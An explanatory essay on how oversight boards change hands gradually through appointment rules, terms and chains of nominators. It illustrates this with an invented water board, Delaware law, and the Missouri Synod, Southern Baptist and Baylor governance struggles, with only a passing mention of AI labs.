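# How appointment rules let oversight boards be captured over time, and what that implies for AI labs

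## How a board changes hands: seats, terms and who fills them

An oversight board is a group with formal power to check an organisation it does not run day to day. Depending on its charter, it may approve budgets, dismiss the chief executive, halt a project or only demand documents. Churches, universities and governments have long used such boards, and AI companies have set up their own since 2014. A board's powers stay the same as its members change, so what it does over ten or twenty years depends heavily on who fills its vacancies.

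Slow capture happens when one side gains lasting control of a board by filling its seats over time under the existing rules. Each appointment is lawful, and most attract little notice. The term doesn't imply that the change is good or bad. Slow capture differs from bribery, which buys the votes of sitting members; from a purge, which removes many members at once; and from a change of mind, in which the same members come to vote differently. These categories can overlap, though, since lawfully adding ten seats in one afternoon is much closer to a purge.

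Most of what follows uses an invented example. A town lets a private company run its waterworks and sets up a nine-member water board with the power to shut down the pumps. The mayor appoints members to six-year terms, three of which end every two years. Then a new mayor takes office, convinced that the board is far too strict.

### The rules behind each seat

The appointer is the person or body entitled to fill a seat, in this case the mayor. Elsewhere it may be the shareholders, a court, an annual meeting or the board itself. A nonprofit corporation can have a sole member, a parent body that holds all the membership rights, usually including the right to choose the trustees and block charter changes. One board can also have several appointers. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, which governs the many American companies incorporated in that state, allows a company's charter to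 let the holders of one class of shares elect their own directors. The charter may also give some directors more votes than others, in which case counting seats can be misleading.

The IRS, the US tax agency, defines a trust as a relationship in which one person holds title to property and must keep or use it for someone else's benefit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter.

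That balancing duty gives directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. The only investors who can sue over the balance are those who together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes a Delaware court decision that widens this discretion: directors selling such a company do not have to seek the highest price at the expense of its public purpose. With this much discretion, the choice of directors matters more than the wording of the duty.

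The length of a term determines how often the appointer can fill a seat. Staggered terms, common on public commissions, end in different years, so only part of the board comes up for replacement at a time. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the appointer. Banning second terms removes that reason, but it also guarantees that seats regularly open for the appointer to fill. The rules must also cover what happens when a term ends and nobody has named a successor. Delaware directors stay in office until a successor qualifies, so an appointer can keep a favored member by not naming a replacement. If the seat instead empties when the term ends, failing to name a successor leaves the board with fewer members.

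The two main kinds of removal are for cause, where the appointer may dismiss a member only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct, and at will, where no reason is needed. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily dismiss a director at will, but they need cause if the board has staggered classes, unless the charter provides otherwise. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains that directors cannot dismiss each other. It also describes a 2010 case in which a Delaware court struck down a proposed bylaw to reduce the size of a board. The dispute was about the removal rules, because abolishing an occupied seat dismisses the person in it.

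Members also leave before their terms end, because they die, fall ill or take other jobs. An appointer who fills these vacancies gets an extra appointment each time, while letting the remaining members fill them gives the choice to the existing majority. If replacements start new terms instead of finishing the old ones, the expiry dates gradually move out of their planned order.

A quorum is the number of members a board needs in order to act. Delaware's default is a majority of all directors, though bylaws can usually lower it to a third. A majority of those present then decides. On a board of nine, the default means that five people can meet and three can carry a vote. At one third, three can meet and two can decide, so a minority that always attends may win when few others do. Empty seats make a quorum harder to reach. If a mayor leaves four of the nine seats vacant and the quorum is still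 a majority of all nine, the board can act only when all five remaining members attend.

The last two rules cover board size and charter amendment. In Delaware, the bylaws set the number of directors, or say how to set it, unless the charter sets the number, in which case only a charter amendment can change it. Whoever can amend the charter can rewrite all the other rules, including those on terms, removal and who appoints directors. If an amendment takes six votes of nine, a patient appointer needs five seats to win ordinary decisions and six to make that control permanent.

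### How long a new majority takes

With *n* seats and terms of *T* years, *n*/*T* seats expire in an average year. Call the number of seats in a majority *m*, and let *a* be the number of sitting members who already sympathise with the appointer and will stay on. An appointer who puts a supporter into every expiring seat then needs about

*T*(*m* − *a*)/*n* years.

For the water board that is 6 × 5/9, or about 3.3 years, if the mayor starts with no allies. With two allies it is 6 × 3/9, or 2 years.

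Under this formula, an appointer who starts with no allies on the board waits slightly more than half a term for a majority, whatever the board's size, because a bare majority is always slightly more than half the seats. With six-year terms, the wait is 3.6 years for a board of five and 3.2 years for a board of fifteen. Longer terms lengthen the wait, but extra seats, if anything, shorten it slightly.

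The formula treats turnover as gradual, but the water board's seats open three at a time. A mayor with no allies on the board needs two rounds of appointments to gain a majority. That takes two years if the first round falls due the week after the election, and four if a round has just passed. The table gives both the formula's figure and the actual range.

| Mayor's position on the nine-seat board | Seats still needed | Formula | Range with three seats every two years |
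|---|---|---|---|
| No allies | 5 | 3.3 years | 2 to 4 years |
| One ally | 4 | 2.7 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Two allies, neither in the next round | 3 | 2 years | 0 to 2 years |
| No allies, six votes wanted to amend the charter | 6 | 4 years | 2 to 4 years |

The condition on the third row matters because one of the two allies may hold a seat that comes up in the next round. Reappointing an ally to that seat adds no supporter, so the mayor ends the round with four and has to wait for another round.

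Staggering the terms makes a mayor's wait for control of the board more predictable, but leaves the average at three years. If all nine terms ended together every six years, a mayor who arrived at a random moment could wait anywhere from no time to six years. Staggering rules out both taking every seat in the first month and waiting the full six years.

*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) makes the same comparison for companies facing a hostile bid, an offer to buy the company that its directors oppose. Typically, a third of a staggered company board comes up for election each year, so a bidder must win two elections and wait between one and two years, or one and a half on average. Electing the whole board every three years would give the same average wait, but some bidders would not have to wait. The paper puts most weight on the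 one-year minimum wait and the need to win twice. After one victory, the bidder's directors are a minority with little power, and the old majority has another year in which circumstances may change in its favor.

Their data support this for takeovers. Among hostile bids for US companies from 1996 to 2000, no bidder won control of an effectively staggered board through board elections, and such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. This is good evidence that delay can defeat a challenger, but it applies only partly to a mayor, a church faction or a large investor with a long horizon. A bidder has to keep its offer open for a year while the company's value moves, which is expensive. Someone who only wants the seats has no offer to keep open, and can lose one round and try again in the next.

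Early resignations are the most common of several things that shorten the wait. If one opponent a year leaves the water board early, about 2.5 seats open each year instead of 1.5, and filling five seats takes about two years. Resignations can also help the defenders, because a member who steps down while a friendly mayor is still in office may keep the seat with the same side for another full term.

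An appointer can take control more quickly by enlarging the board, adding enough seats for supporters to outnumber opponents. After one round, the mayor has three supporters and six opponents, so four extra seats would give the mayor seven of thirteen. On the first day, with no supporters, the mayor would need ten extra seats, for ten of nineteen. An appointer who can remove members at will doesn't have to wait. For these reasons, Bebchuk and colleagues count a staggered board as effective only if shareholders can neither dismiss directors without cause nor enlarge the board and fill the new seats.

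All of this assumes that appointees vote as the appointer hopes, but some will not. A mayor who wants to guard against one defection needs six supporters, which takes four years by the formula.

### Appointment chains

Those who appoint a board's members have often been appointed themselves. An appointment chain is a series of bodies in which each chooses the next, ending with the board. Church conventions have used this arrangement.

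A farmers' cooperative might have 20,000 members and a nine-seat inspection board on the same six-year cycle. Each year the members at the annual meeting elect a chair, who names a selection panel of five to fill any expired seats. If 1,000 members attend, 501 of them can elect the chair, whose panel then fills all three expired seats. The other 499 voters have no influence over those seats, and the 19,000 members who stayed at home may not know that the seats were filled.

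A faction can control the board by winning the chair, provided that the panel does what the chair wants and the board does what the panel wants. It doesn't need to campaign inside the panel or the board, or to win a majority of the whole membership. But three seats are not a majority of the board, so its candidate must also win the chair two years later, when the next three fall due. The year in between hardly matters, because a new chair names a new panel anyway. If the panellists had fixed, staggered terms of their own, the faction would have to gain control of the panel before it could start on the board, which would take longer.

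A faction that wins only a later step in the appointment process is in a weaker position. It may control the panel for a round, but the next chair can replace the panel.

### Boards that choose their own successors

On a self-perpetuating board, the sitting members choose who joins them. There is no outside appointer to win over, and the formula no longer applies. The outcome depends on whether a faction holds more or less than half the seats.

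Suppose the water board has ten seats, members leave one at a time, and the remaining nine elect each successor by majority vote. If five of those nine belong to one faction and always elect one of their own, the faction will hold six of the ten seats after the first vote. Whoever leaves next, it will still have at least five of the remaining nine votes, so it can fill every later vacancy and never lose control. A faction with four of the nine votes gets only the seats that the majority chooses to give it. The threshold effect is this difference in control caused by a single seat.

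*Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations* (Moisson and Tirole, 2026) models how control can change hands on a board whose members choose their new colleagues. Each member gains an amount *s* from a talented new colleague and a smaller amount *b* from a like-minded one. In the basic model, a majority with votes to spare appoints the better candidate, whichever side they are on. Only a bare majority, such as five of nine, may choose a weaker candidate from its own side to keep control. It does so if *s* is only slightly larger than *b*, but if *s* is much larger, it appoints on merit and accepts that it may lose control. Members who care more about the future are more willing to protect their majority, because control is valuable at every later vacancy.

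The two sides in the model need not be alike. One may strongly prefer candidates of its own kind while the other appoints on merit even when control is at stake. For a range of values of *s*, the factional side then ends up with a secure majority, regardless of who held the board at the start. Moisson and Tirole call this the weak-link principle. If the merit-minded side has five of the nine sitting members and the best candidate belongs to the other side, it appoints that person, which leaves the board at five each. At the next departure there is an even chance that the merit-minded side loses a member. If it does, the factional side has five of nine and can keep its majority indefinitely.

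Real boards are less predictable, because members miss meetings and newcomers can turn out to hold different views than expected. In the model, uncertain attendance can lead a majority to reject better candidates from the other side even when it is already several votes ahead, because it wants a buffer against absences.

The opinions on a self-perpetuating board can also shift a long way without an organised faction. In *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups*, Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2016) placed committee members on a line according to their opinions and let each prefer the candidate closer to them. Suppose five members sit at positions 1 to 5, and the member at 1 is up for renewal against a newcomer at 6. The members at 4 and 5 are closer to the newcomer, and those at 2 and 3 are closer to the old member. In the model, the votes of half of the other four are enough to replace a member,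 so the committee now runs from 2 to 6. After four more replacements of the same kind, it runs from 6 to 10, with nobody left in the original range.

If one more vote is required, three of the four other members must agree, and the swap fails. More generally, Alon and colleagues proved that a committee whose members all differ can drift without limit under simple majority, but that requiring even one more vote bounds the drift. This worst case assumes that somebody hostile picks both the member up for renewal and the challenger. Still, it suggests that controlling nominations can matter as much as controlling votes.

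*The dynamics of diversity on corporate boards* (2024) cites a finding by Cai, Nguyen and Walkling that most new company directors have ties to sitting ones. It also cites Westphal and Stern, who found that when boards appoint someone who differs from them in one respect, that person tends to resemble them in others. Recruiting this way slows a takeover from outside but does nothing to restore a board once its majority has changed.

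### Capture or correction

After four years, the mayor has six supporters on the water board, and it starts approving pumping plans that it used to refuse. The mayor's friends call this a correction. They say the old members had blocked a badly needed main for a decade, the mayor campaigned openly against them, and the voters agreed. Opponents reply that the water company paid for the campaign, and that the town staggered the terms to keep one election from deciding who controls the board. The two sides can agree on every appointment, date and vote count and still disagree about whether the board was corrected or captured.

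Scholars of regulation usually mean more by capture than a change of control. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the field, quotes Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's definition of "strong" capture and notes that it sets a high bar. Under that definition, regulation must move repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's intent and action. To show that this happened to the water board, somebody would have to show that its rulings shifted towards the company, that the shift harmed the public, and that the company brought it about. The list of appointments doesn't establish any of this, although it may suggest where to look.

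Capture is hard to prove even when the board's rulings are available. Carpenter (2014) acknowledges in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that scholars have substantial difficulty showing that capture exists and how far it goes, and that generations of research have produced evidence of partial correlation. Capture would produce a correlation between new members and friendlier rulings, but so would a legitimate correction if the old board had been too strict.

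Some facts help distinguish correction from capture. The mayor's case is stronger if the aim was public before the vote, and if the new members can defend their rulings by reference to the board's original purpose. It is weaker if the appointees have money at stake in the company. It also matters whether the new majority changes the rules. If it leaves the terms and the appointer alone, the next mayor can change the board back in the same way and in about the same time. If the six supporters amend the charter so that no later mayor can do what this one did, it is much harder to argue that the mayor merely corrected the board.

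## Two church takeovers, 1969 to 1994

Between 1969 and 1994 conservatives won control of two large American Protestant denominations, and with it the boards that ran their seminaries, the schools that train clergy. Both campaigns centred on inerrancy, the belief that the Bible contains no errors. Their opponents mostly called themselves moderates. They included scholars who read the Bible as a flawed historical document, and pastors who held conservative beliefs but disliked the campaign.

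### The Missouri Synod

The Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod had nearly three million members and owned Concordia Seminary in St. Louis. In the summer of 1969 its convention elected J.A.O. Preus, a conservative, as president of the Synod, and the more liberal John Tietjen became president of Concordia. Preus soon accused Concordia's professors of teaching false doctrine, but he could not dismiss them himself. The seminary answered to a Board of Control. *Academic Freedom and Tenure*, an investigation by the American Association of University Professors, explains that delegates elected this board at the Synod's convention, which met every two years.

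The 1971 convention's elections went against Preus and left the seminary's board more liberal than before, according to Christianity Today's *Missouri Lutheran Showdown* (1973). In June 1972 the board reported that it had so far found no false doctrine. But the Synod's president also filled the seats of a second body, the Board for Higher Education, which had to approve every seminary appointment and normally did so as a formality. In May 1972 it refused to approve a new contract for Arlis Ehlen, an Old Testament professor whom the seminary's board had voted to keep for another year. Preus had found a way to block the seminary board's appointments, although he couldn't yet choose its members.

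At the 1973 convention in New Orleans, Preus won a second term with 606 of 1,057 votes. He had appointed all sixteen committees that drafted the convention's business, and his supporters gave delegates a list of recommended candidates, nearly all of whom won. Four years after his first election, the Board of Control had a majority on his side. Delegates then voted 574 to 451 to refer the charges against the faculty to this new board. They also cut the vote needed to end debate from two-thirds to a simple majority, so the victory came from changing the rules as well as filling seats.

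The board suspended Tietjen in August 1973, withdrew the suspension when a Synod commission found that it broke the disciplinary rules, and suspended him again in January 1974. Most of the students and forty of the roughly fifty professors stopped going to class in protest. The board dismissed the protesting professors, and on February 19 they and their students walked out to start a seminary in exile. In 2023, the Synod's convention gave thanks for the outcome by a nearly unanimous voice vote (Diefenthaler 2025). The vote is weak evidence that the board was right, because many who thought it was wrong had left the Synod decades earlier.

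### The Southern Baptist chain

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States and had 13.6 million members in 1981. Its churches govern themselves, but together they own six seminaries and several agencies, including two mission boards and a publishing house. Each seminary and agency has its own trustees. Once a year the churches send delegates, called messengers, to a national meeting.

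Missouri Synod delegates could change the seminary board in a single vote. Southern Baptist messengers also elect trustees, but they vote on a slate produced by a chain of appointments. Under the Southern Baptist Convention's bylaws, the president confers with the vice presidents and then appoints, without a vote, a Committee on Committees with two members from each qualifying state. That committee proposes the members of the Committee on Nominations (called the Committee on Boards in the 1980s), and messengers vote on the list. The Committee on Nominations spends the next year choosing a candidate for every open trustee seat, and messengers vote on those candidates at the following meeting.

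A president's choices therefore reach the boards two years after the election. Adrian Rogers, a Memphis pastor, won in June 1979 and named his Committee on Committees in time for the June 1980 meeting. Messengers there elected the nominating committee it had proposed, which presented its slate of trustees in June 1981. Messengers at the 1981 meeting put about 90 conservatives into vacant seats, according to Christianity Today's *Southern Baptist Conservatives Hold the Line against Moderate Challenge* (1981).

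Trustees serve staggered terms. On the Executive Committee, which handles the Southern Baptist Convention's business between meetings, terms last four years and a quarter of them end each year. The SBC Executive Committee's *EC Bylaws* allow two terms in a row. Seats at Gateway Seminary in California appear to last five years, based on the 2025 nominations in the Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper, which also lists sitting trustees eligible for a second term. Presidents have much less time, since the Convention's constitution requires them to stand for election every year and step down after two years.

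### Why the plan needed a decade

Paul Pressler, a Houston judge, and Paige Patterson, who went on to run a Bible college in Dallas, met in the late 1960s and found they both objected to liberal scholarship in the seminaries. Their strategy came from Bill Powell, a Convention employee who had studied the bylaws. Powell reasoned that if conservatives won the presidency for ten years in a row, they could replace the trustees, and the new trustees could replace the heads of every seminary and agency. Pressler later gave Powell full credit for the research, according to Baptist Press' *25 years ago, conservative resurgence got its start* (2004).

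Conservatives had held the presidency before without using it this way. W.A. Criswell, who was elected twice in the late 1960s, let Porter Routh, the head of the Executive Committee's staff, give him a list of names to appoint. When the planners explained the chain of appointments to Criswell a decade later, he said things could have been different if he had known. Under Criswell, at least, the staff had in practice gained the power to start the chain, and were helping to choose the people who would choose their supervisors.

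The formula for the time to a majority gives slightly more than half a term, but second terms lengthen it. On a seminary board with five-year terms and no conservatives in 1979, the slates of 1981, 1982 and 1983 would fill three-fifths of the seats if the nominating committee replaced everyone whose term ended. If it gave every eligible trustee a second term, only a tenth of the seats would change hands each year, and the majority would come with the sixth slate, in 1986. Actual practice was probably between the two. The Biblical Recorder reported that the 2020 slate for the 86-member Executive Committee had 13 new members and 8 returning ones. At that pace, a faction with no seats would need four slates to win a majority.

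Even the slower estimate comes to seven years from Rogers's election. The other three years or so of Powell's decade allowed time for a new board majority to replace a seminary president, either by waiting for one to retire or by finding the votes and the nerve to push one out. Because no convention president could serve more than two years in a row, the group had to win the office at least five times with a new or returning candidate to hold it for ten years.

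### Twelve elections

Conservative candidates won every presidential election from 1979 to 1990, six of which are in the table. In another, in 1981, Bailey Smith won re-election with 60% of the vote.

| Meeting | Winner | Share of vote | Messengers registered or votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, Houston | Adrian Rogers | 51% | about 15,000 messengers |
| 1985, Dallas | Charles Stanley | 55% | 45,519 messengers |
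| 1986, Atlanta | Adrian Rogers | 54.2% | 40,889 messengers |
| 1988, San Antonio | Jerry Vines | about 51% | about 32,000 votes |
| 1989, Las Vegas | Jerry Vines | 57% | 20,202 messengers |
| 1990, New Orleans | Morris Chapman | 58% | about 38,000 votes |

The figures for 1979, 1981 and 1988 come from Baptist Press, and those for 1990 come from the Roanoke Times. The rest come from The Pathway, a Missouri Baptist newspaper, and from three convention reports in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today: *Church Politics Lead to a Showdown at the Southern Baptist Convention*, *Conservatives Tighten Their Hold on the Southern Baptist Convention* and *Baptists Take Few Chances in Las Vegas*.

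Conservative organisers won through turnout. They persuaded friendly churches to send as many messengers as the rules allowed, at least for the presidential vote, according to Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists Conservatives Make It 12-0*. Pressler liked to tell of a family with five children who drove non-stop from Indiana to Los Angeles in 1981, voted, and drove straight home because they could not afford a motel.

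In 1988 Vines won by 692 votes, so he would have lost if about 350 people had switched sides. But a narrow win started the same chain of appointments as a wide one. If the trustee slates had reflected the votes in the table, moderates would have continued to choose more than 40% of new trustees, but the chain did not guarantee them any.

A moderate win in 1988 would also have come late. The winner would have shaped the 1990 trustee slate and, if re-elected, the 1991 slate. By then conservatives had been filling seats for nine years, and moderates would have needed a run of victories to undo that.

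### The seminaries change hands

By early 1989 nearly every Southern Baptist board had a conservative majority. The first visible results had come in 1987, when the trustees of Golden Gate Seminary (now Gateway) chose William Crews as president. Baptist Press counts him as the first conservative to head any of the Convention's institutions during the takeover. That October, Randall Lolley resigned as president of Southeastern Seminary in North Carolina after his trustees voted to hire only professors who followed the denomination's statement of faith. Christianity Today's *Conservatives Rule Southern Baptists* (1988) attributes his departure to conservative pressure.

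Control of these two boards must have changed by 1987, eight years after Rogers's first win and six years after his first slate of trustees. That fits the slower of the two estimates above, in which most incumbents get their second term, but doesn't prove it, because control can change well before a board acts.

The two largest changes took longer. In 1990 a new trustee accused Roy Honeycutt, the president of Southern Seminary in Louisville, of not believing the Bible, but Honeycutt stayed until Albert Mohler, a conservative, succeeded him in 1993. Russell Dilday of Southwestern Seminary in Fort Worth had criticised the movement from the convention stage in 1984, warning against a group of the orthodox "watching to catch a brother in a statement that sounds heretical", as Baptist News Global quotes him. The trustees abruptly dismissed him in March 1994, objecting to his views on scripture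 and his lack of support for the conservative movement. The theology faculty insisted that he had always kept to the statement of faith. Later that year Kenneth Hemphill became the last new conservative head on Baptist Press's list.

The agencies also came under conservative control. The head of the publishing house resigned under pressure in 1991, and a conservative former president of the Convention replaced him. The head of the foreign mission board retired in 1992.

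In 1990 the Executive Committee dismissed the two senior editors of Baptist Press, the Convention's news service, without giving a reason. Moderates believed the editors were fired for coverage that conservatives disliked, and they set up a rival service, which became Baptist News Global. Both outlets are therefore products of the dispute they report on, so their dates and vote counts are more reliable than their accounts of people's motives.

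### What the moderates tried

Moderates ran rival candidates for the presidency and eventually copied the conservatives' turnout campaign. Their largest effort came in Dallas in 1985, when they backed Winfred Moore, a Texas pastor, against Stanley. Gregory Wills, a Southern Baptist historian, told Baptist Press that moderates had mobilised all their resources for that meeting. Moore lost, and messengers made him first vice president, a post with no power to make appointments. He ran for president again in 1986 and lost. In 1988 an appeal for a compromise candidate failed. Daniel Vestal, an Atlanta minister, lost in 1989 and 1990.

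The moderates also tried to interrupt the chain of appointments at its second step. Stanley's Committee on Committees had proposed a 52-member nominating committee to the Dallas meeting. A messenger named Slatton moved to replace the entire list with leaders of the state Baptist conventions, arguing that Baptists in each state had already elected them. A federal appeals court described what happened next in *Crowder v. Southern Baptist Convention* (11th Cir. 1987).

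Stanley, who was chairing the meeting, ruled that Slatton could challenge the names only one by one. Slatton appealed to the floor, and the messengers overruled Stanley. When the meeting resumed that evening, Stanley ruled that the floor could not amend the list at all. Under the bylaws, the Committee on Committees "shall" nominate the members, and he took this to mean that nobody else could. He refused to recognise messengers who tried to raise points of order. He then called the vote, and a majority approved the original names. So the president both appointed the first committee and decided whether anyone could change its list.

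Robert and Julia Crowder, two of the messengers, asked the Executive Committee to correct these rulings. The committee instead confirmed the election, reasoning that the nominees would have won anyway and that the 1986 meeting could reject any trustees they put forward. The Crowders and others went to court. A federal judge ruled against them in May 1986, and the appeals court agreed the following year, without deciding whether Stanley had read the bylaws correctly. The judges held that the First Amendment left the makeup of a church's governing committees to the church. They noted that nobody had alleged fraud or collusion and that property ownership was not in dispute.

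By the time of the ruling, the Convention had met twice more. The ruling's reasoning applies only to religious bodies, so a court could not use it to reject a complaint that the chair of a secular charity had broken the bylaws. The ruling leaves open whether the 1985 vote counts as slow capture, since the Crowders claimed that Stanley had broken the rules. Even if they were right, one year's nominating committee would have affected only one of ten or more slates of trustees.

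The current bylaws let messengers amend the list, but only one name at a time, as Stanley first ruled. To change a majority of a 52-member list, somebody would have to win 27 separate votes.

The Dallas meeting also set up a 22-member Peace Committee to investigate both sides' complaints. Moderates gained little from it. While it deliberated, the appointment chain kept producing trustee slates, and messengers voted on them in 1986 and 1987. In its 1987 report, the committee sided mostly with the conservatives and traced the controversy mainly to differing views of the Bible.

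After the 1990 defeat, the moderates stopped contesting the presidency. About 6,000 of them formed the Cooperative Baptist Fellowship in May 1991 to fund missions separately, according to Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists Conservatives Reign at Convention*, and a month later Chapman won re-election unopposed. Some Baptist colleges avoided the takeover by rewriting their charters so they could choose their own trustees. The national seminaries cannot do the same under the current bylaws. Every charter must let the Convention elect the trustees, and no charter can be amended without the Convention's consent.

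### Restoration or takeover

Conservatives believed the members were recovering institutions that they owned and paid for. They pointed to a book from the early 1960s, published by the denomination's own press, in which a seminary professor denied that Adam and Eve were historical figures. They also cited a 1971 resolution supporting legal abortion in some circumstances and a 1976 student thesis at Southern Seminary. In the thesis's survey, 87% of first-year students had no doubt that Jesus was the divine Son of God, compared with 63% of final-year students. The survey compared two groups at different stages, so it can't establish that the teaching caused the difference, but it gave churches a concrete reason to worry about the teaching they were funding.

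The conservatives' best evidence of the members' views was a Gallup poll, cited by Christianity Today in 1981, in which 94% of Southern Baptist pastors said they believed in biblical inerrancy. If the boards were supposed to reflect the churches, the seminaries should not have had so many professors who rejected inerrancy.

Christianity Today's *Southern Baptist Conservatives Win Again* (1982) reports that moderates called the campaign a "naked grab for power", and by 1988 critics were complaining in the Los Angeles Times of a "denominational dictatorship". They objected that narrow majorities at a single meeting had taken everything. Even the record attendance of 1985 was about 0.3% of the denomination's 14.3 million members. Vestal argued that the two sides did not really differ over belief in the Bible. He said his voters did not want liberalism in the seminaries either, but wanted a denomination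 that left room for freedom of conscience.

The Gallup figure gives Vestal some support. If 94% of pastors held to inerrancy and the elections had been a vote on it, conservatives should have won by far more than 55 to 45. Not all messengers were pastors, and moderate churches may have sent more messengers, but a gap that large suggests many believers in inerrancy voted against the people campaigning for it.

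The complaint about small meetings is less persuasive. Conservatives won 51% of the vote at a meeting of about 15,000 people, and 55% at one three times the size, after moderates had brought everyone they could. Both sides could see the rules, and the conservatives' aim was public, since a 1986 convention report in Christianity Today had already described the ten-year plan. On those points, the campaign looks like a correction that a majority of active churches supported. The treatment of the losing minority is harder to defend, because winning 55% of the vote does not by itself justify excluding the other 45% of voters from the boards.

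The winners left the chain of appointments mostly unchanged, but they rewrote the statement of faith in 2000, and the current bylaws require every trustee to affirm it. A later faction could use the same route if its candidates accepted the winners' doctrine.

### The same route, 2021 to 2026

The Conservative Baptist Network and its allies soon tried to take over the convention, arguing that the heirs of the 1979 victory had grown too liberal, especially on race and on women in ministry. Supporters flew pirate flags and promised to "take the ship", according to Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists' Nuanced Divides on Display at Annual Meeting* (2024).

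The network came close in 2021, when Mike Stone, a Georgia pastor, lost a runoff for the Convention's presidency to Ed Litton by 6,278 votes to 6,834, according to SBC Voices, a Southern Baptist website. The following June, the network's candidates lost three contests for leadership of the Executive Committee. They also lost the presidency of the Pastors' Conference, a separate preaching event, by 608 votes to 690. Baptist News Global called these contests an early test of strength. The next day Tom Ascol, the network's candidate for president of the Convention, also lost. In 2024 the presidential contest no longer had two clear sides, and Clint Pressley won from a field of six after three rounds of voting.

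The challengers finally won the Convention's presidency in June 2026, when Willy Rice, a Florida pastor who had warned of doctrinal drift and compromise, defeated Josh Powell of South Carolina by 5,217 votes to 3,821, or 57.56% to 42.16%. Wingfield (2026), in *Conservative reformers win SBC presidency*, counts Rice as the first reform candidate in 35 years to beat an institutional one. The two men agreed on almost all doctrine, including a ban on churches with women pastors, but differed over whether the Convention's leaders deserved trust. Religion News Service's *Willy Rice, Florida pastor and abuse crisis skeptic, elected SBC president* (2026) describes the result as a triumph for critics who thought the denomination had lost its way.

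Winning the presidency of the Southern Baptist Convention now takes far fewer votes than in the 1980s. In 2026, 9,063 messengers cast ballots, according to Hallels' *Willy Rice Elected President of the Southern Baptist Convention* (2026), so a faction could have won with about 4,500 votes. In 1985 it would have needed roughly five times as many.

Rice has not yet changed a board. The committee that chose the 2026 nominating committee took office before his election and reported to the same June meeting (Biblical Recorder, 2026). If Rice follows the normal calendar, his own Committee on Committees will meet in June 2027, and the first trustees it leads to will take their seats in June 2028. A second term would add the 2029 slate. Even if no sitting trustees are renewed, those two slates would replace only half the members of a board with four-year terms and two-fifths of a board with five-year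 terms. Unless the faction already has allies among the remaining trustees, it will need another of its candidates to win the presidency in 2028 to gain a majority.

Two current proposals would affect who can take part. Good Faith Media's *RIP, SBC* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the 2026 meeting voted 75% in favor of a constitutional amendment excluding churches with women pastors. If two-thirds of messengers approve it again in 2027, those churches will no longer be able to send messengers. In September 2026 Rice also proposed adding an article on gender and marriage to the statement of faith, according to Christianity Daily's *SBC President Seeks New Baptist Faith & Message Article* (2026). Trustees would have to affirm that article too. Supporters believe both measures clarify what Southern Baptists already believe, and most messengers probably agree with them. But the amendment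 would remove some likely opponents from the electorate, and the new article would bar dissenters from the boards.

The trustee system has also drawn criticism from the right. Convention officials defend it. In 2025 Jeff Iorg, the president of the Executive Committee, promoted a new financial plan that relied on trustees to supervise the seminaries and agencies (Barkley, 2025, *Southern Baptists to vote on Business and Financial Plan*). In *Seeking a Convention That Is Not Southern Baptist In Name Only*, Schrock argues that many trustees are in no position to supervise them. They get little training, and some complain that they cannot see the financial information they need. Because the rules distribute seats by state, people with no background in finance review accounts, and people with no theological education oversee professors. Schrock suspects that, with hundreds of seats to fill, the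 nominating committee sometimes just looks for anyone willing to serve.

Schrock, a Virginia pastor, wants better training, stricter accountability and a new way of selecting trustees. He would have businesspeople oversee money and theologians oversee teaching, and he would choose trustees for their commitment to the statement of faith, without regard to diversity. He also suggests that the Convention might resize the boards or assign trustees to seminaries by region.

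Expert trustees might well be harder for a seminary's staff to manage, but they would be no harder for a faction to appoint, because Schrock's proposals leave the president at the head of the appointment chain. Changing that would take a two-thirds vote to amend the bylaws. Rice won the power of appointment with 57.56% of the vote, which would not have been enough to remove that power from the presidency.

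## Baptist colleges that rewrote their charters, 1986 to the 2010s

Most Baptist colleges in the United States were tied to state conventions, which are separate from the national one. In the 1980s, several state conventions elected every trustee of their colleges. As conservatives won the national boards, moderate trustees could see that whoever controlled a state convention would control its colleges. But replacing trustees as their terms expired would take years, and the old trustees could still vote in the meantime. Several boards used that time to amend their charters so that trustees would elect their own successors.

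For some colleges, this undid an older bargain. According to one account quoted by Baptist News Global, the state conventions had offered struggling colleges money in return for complete control of their boards. The Tennessee Baptist Convention had elected Carson-Newman College's trustees since 1919. When those trustees voted 29 to 5 to choose their own successors, they returned to the college's original method, according to Baptist Press' *Carson-Newman trustees vote to elect their successors*.

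### Baylor, 1990

Baylor University in Waco was the largest Baptist university in the world, and the Baptist General Convention of Texas had elected its whole board since 1886. On September 21, 1990, the trustees, all chosen by the convention, amended the charter without asking it. The change let the board elect its own members, who became known as regents. Baptist News Global describes the aim as preventing a "fundamentalist takeover".

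The trustees could do this because Baylor had no legal members and needed no outside consent to amend its charter. The charter had given the convention the right to elect the board for a century, but no power to veto amendments.

The convention had chosen all 48 trustees, but under the new plan it chose only a quarter of the board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Debate Over Control of Baylor University Divides Texas Baptists*. A faction that won the Texas convention could fill that quarter with reliable supporters and would still need the votes of more than a third of the other regents for a majority.

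The dispute peaked in November 1991, when the Texas convention met on Baylor's campus to vote on the university's future. Moderates accused their opponents of reserving nearly half the city's hotel rooms on the first day of booking. David Sweet, a pastor who opposed the charter change, wrote that trustees who "refuse to take the risks that democracy entails" should ask whether they were truly Baptists.

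Baylor and the convention settled that year. In the agreement, which Baptist News Global quotes, Baylor accepted that all its directors would be Baptists. In return, the convention recognised Baylor as a "nonmember corporation" with full power to amend its articles without the convention's approval. That power mattered more to Baylor than a quarter of the seats did to the convention, because the regents could use it to change the convention's share too.

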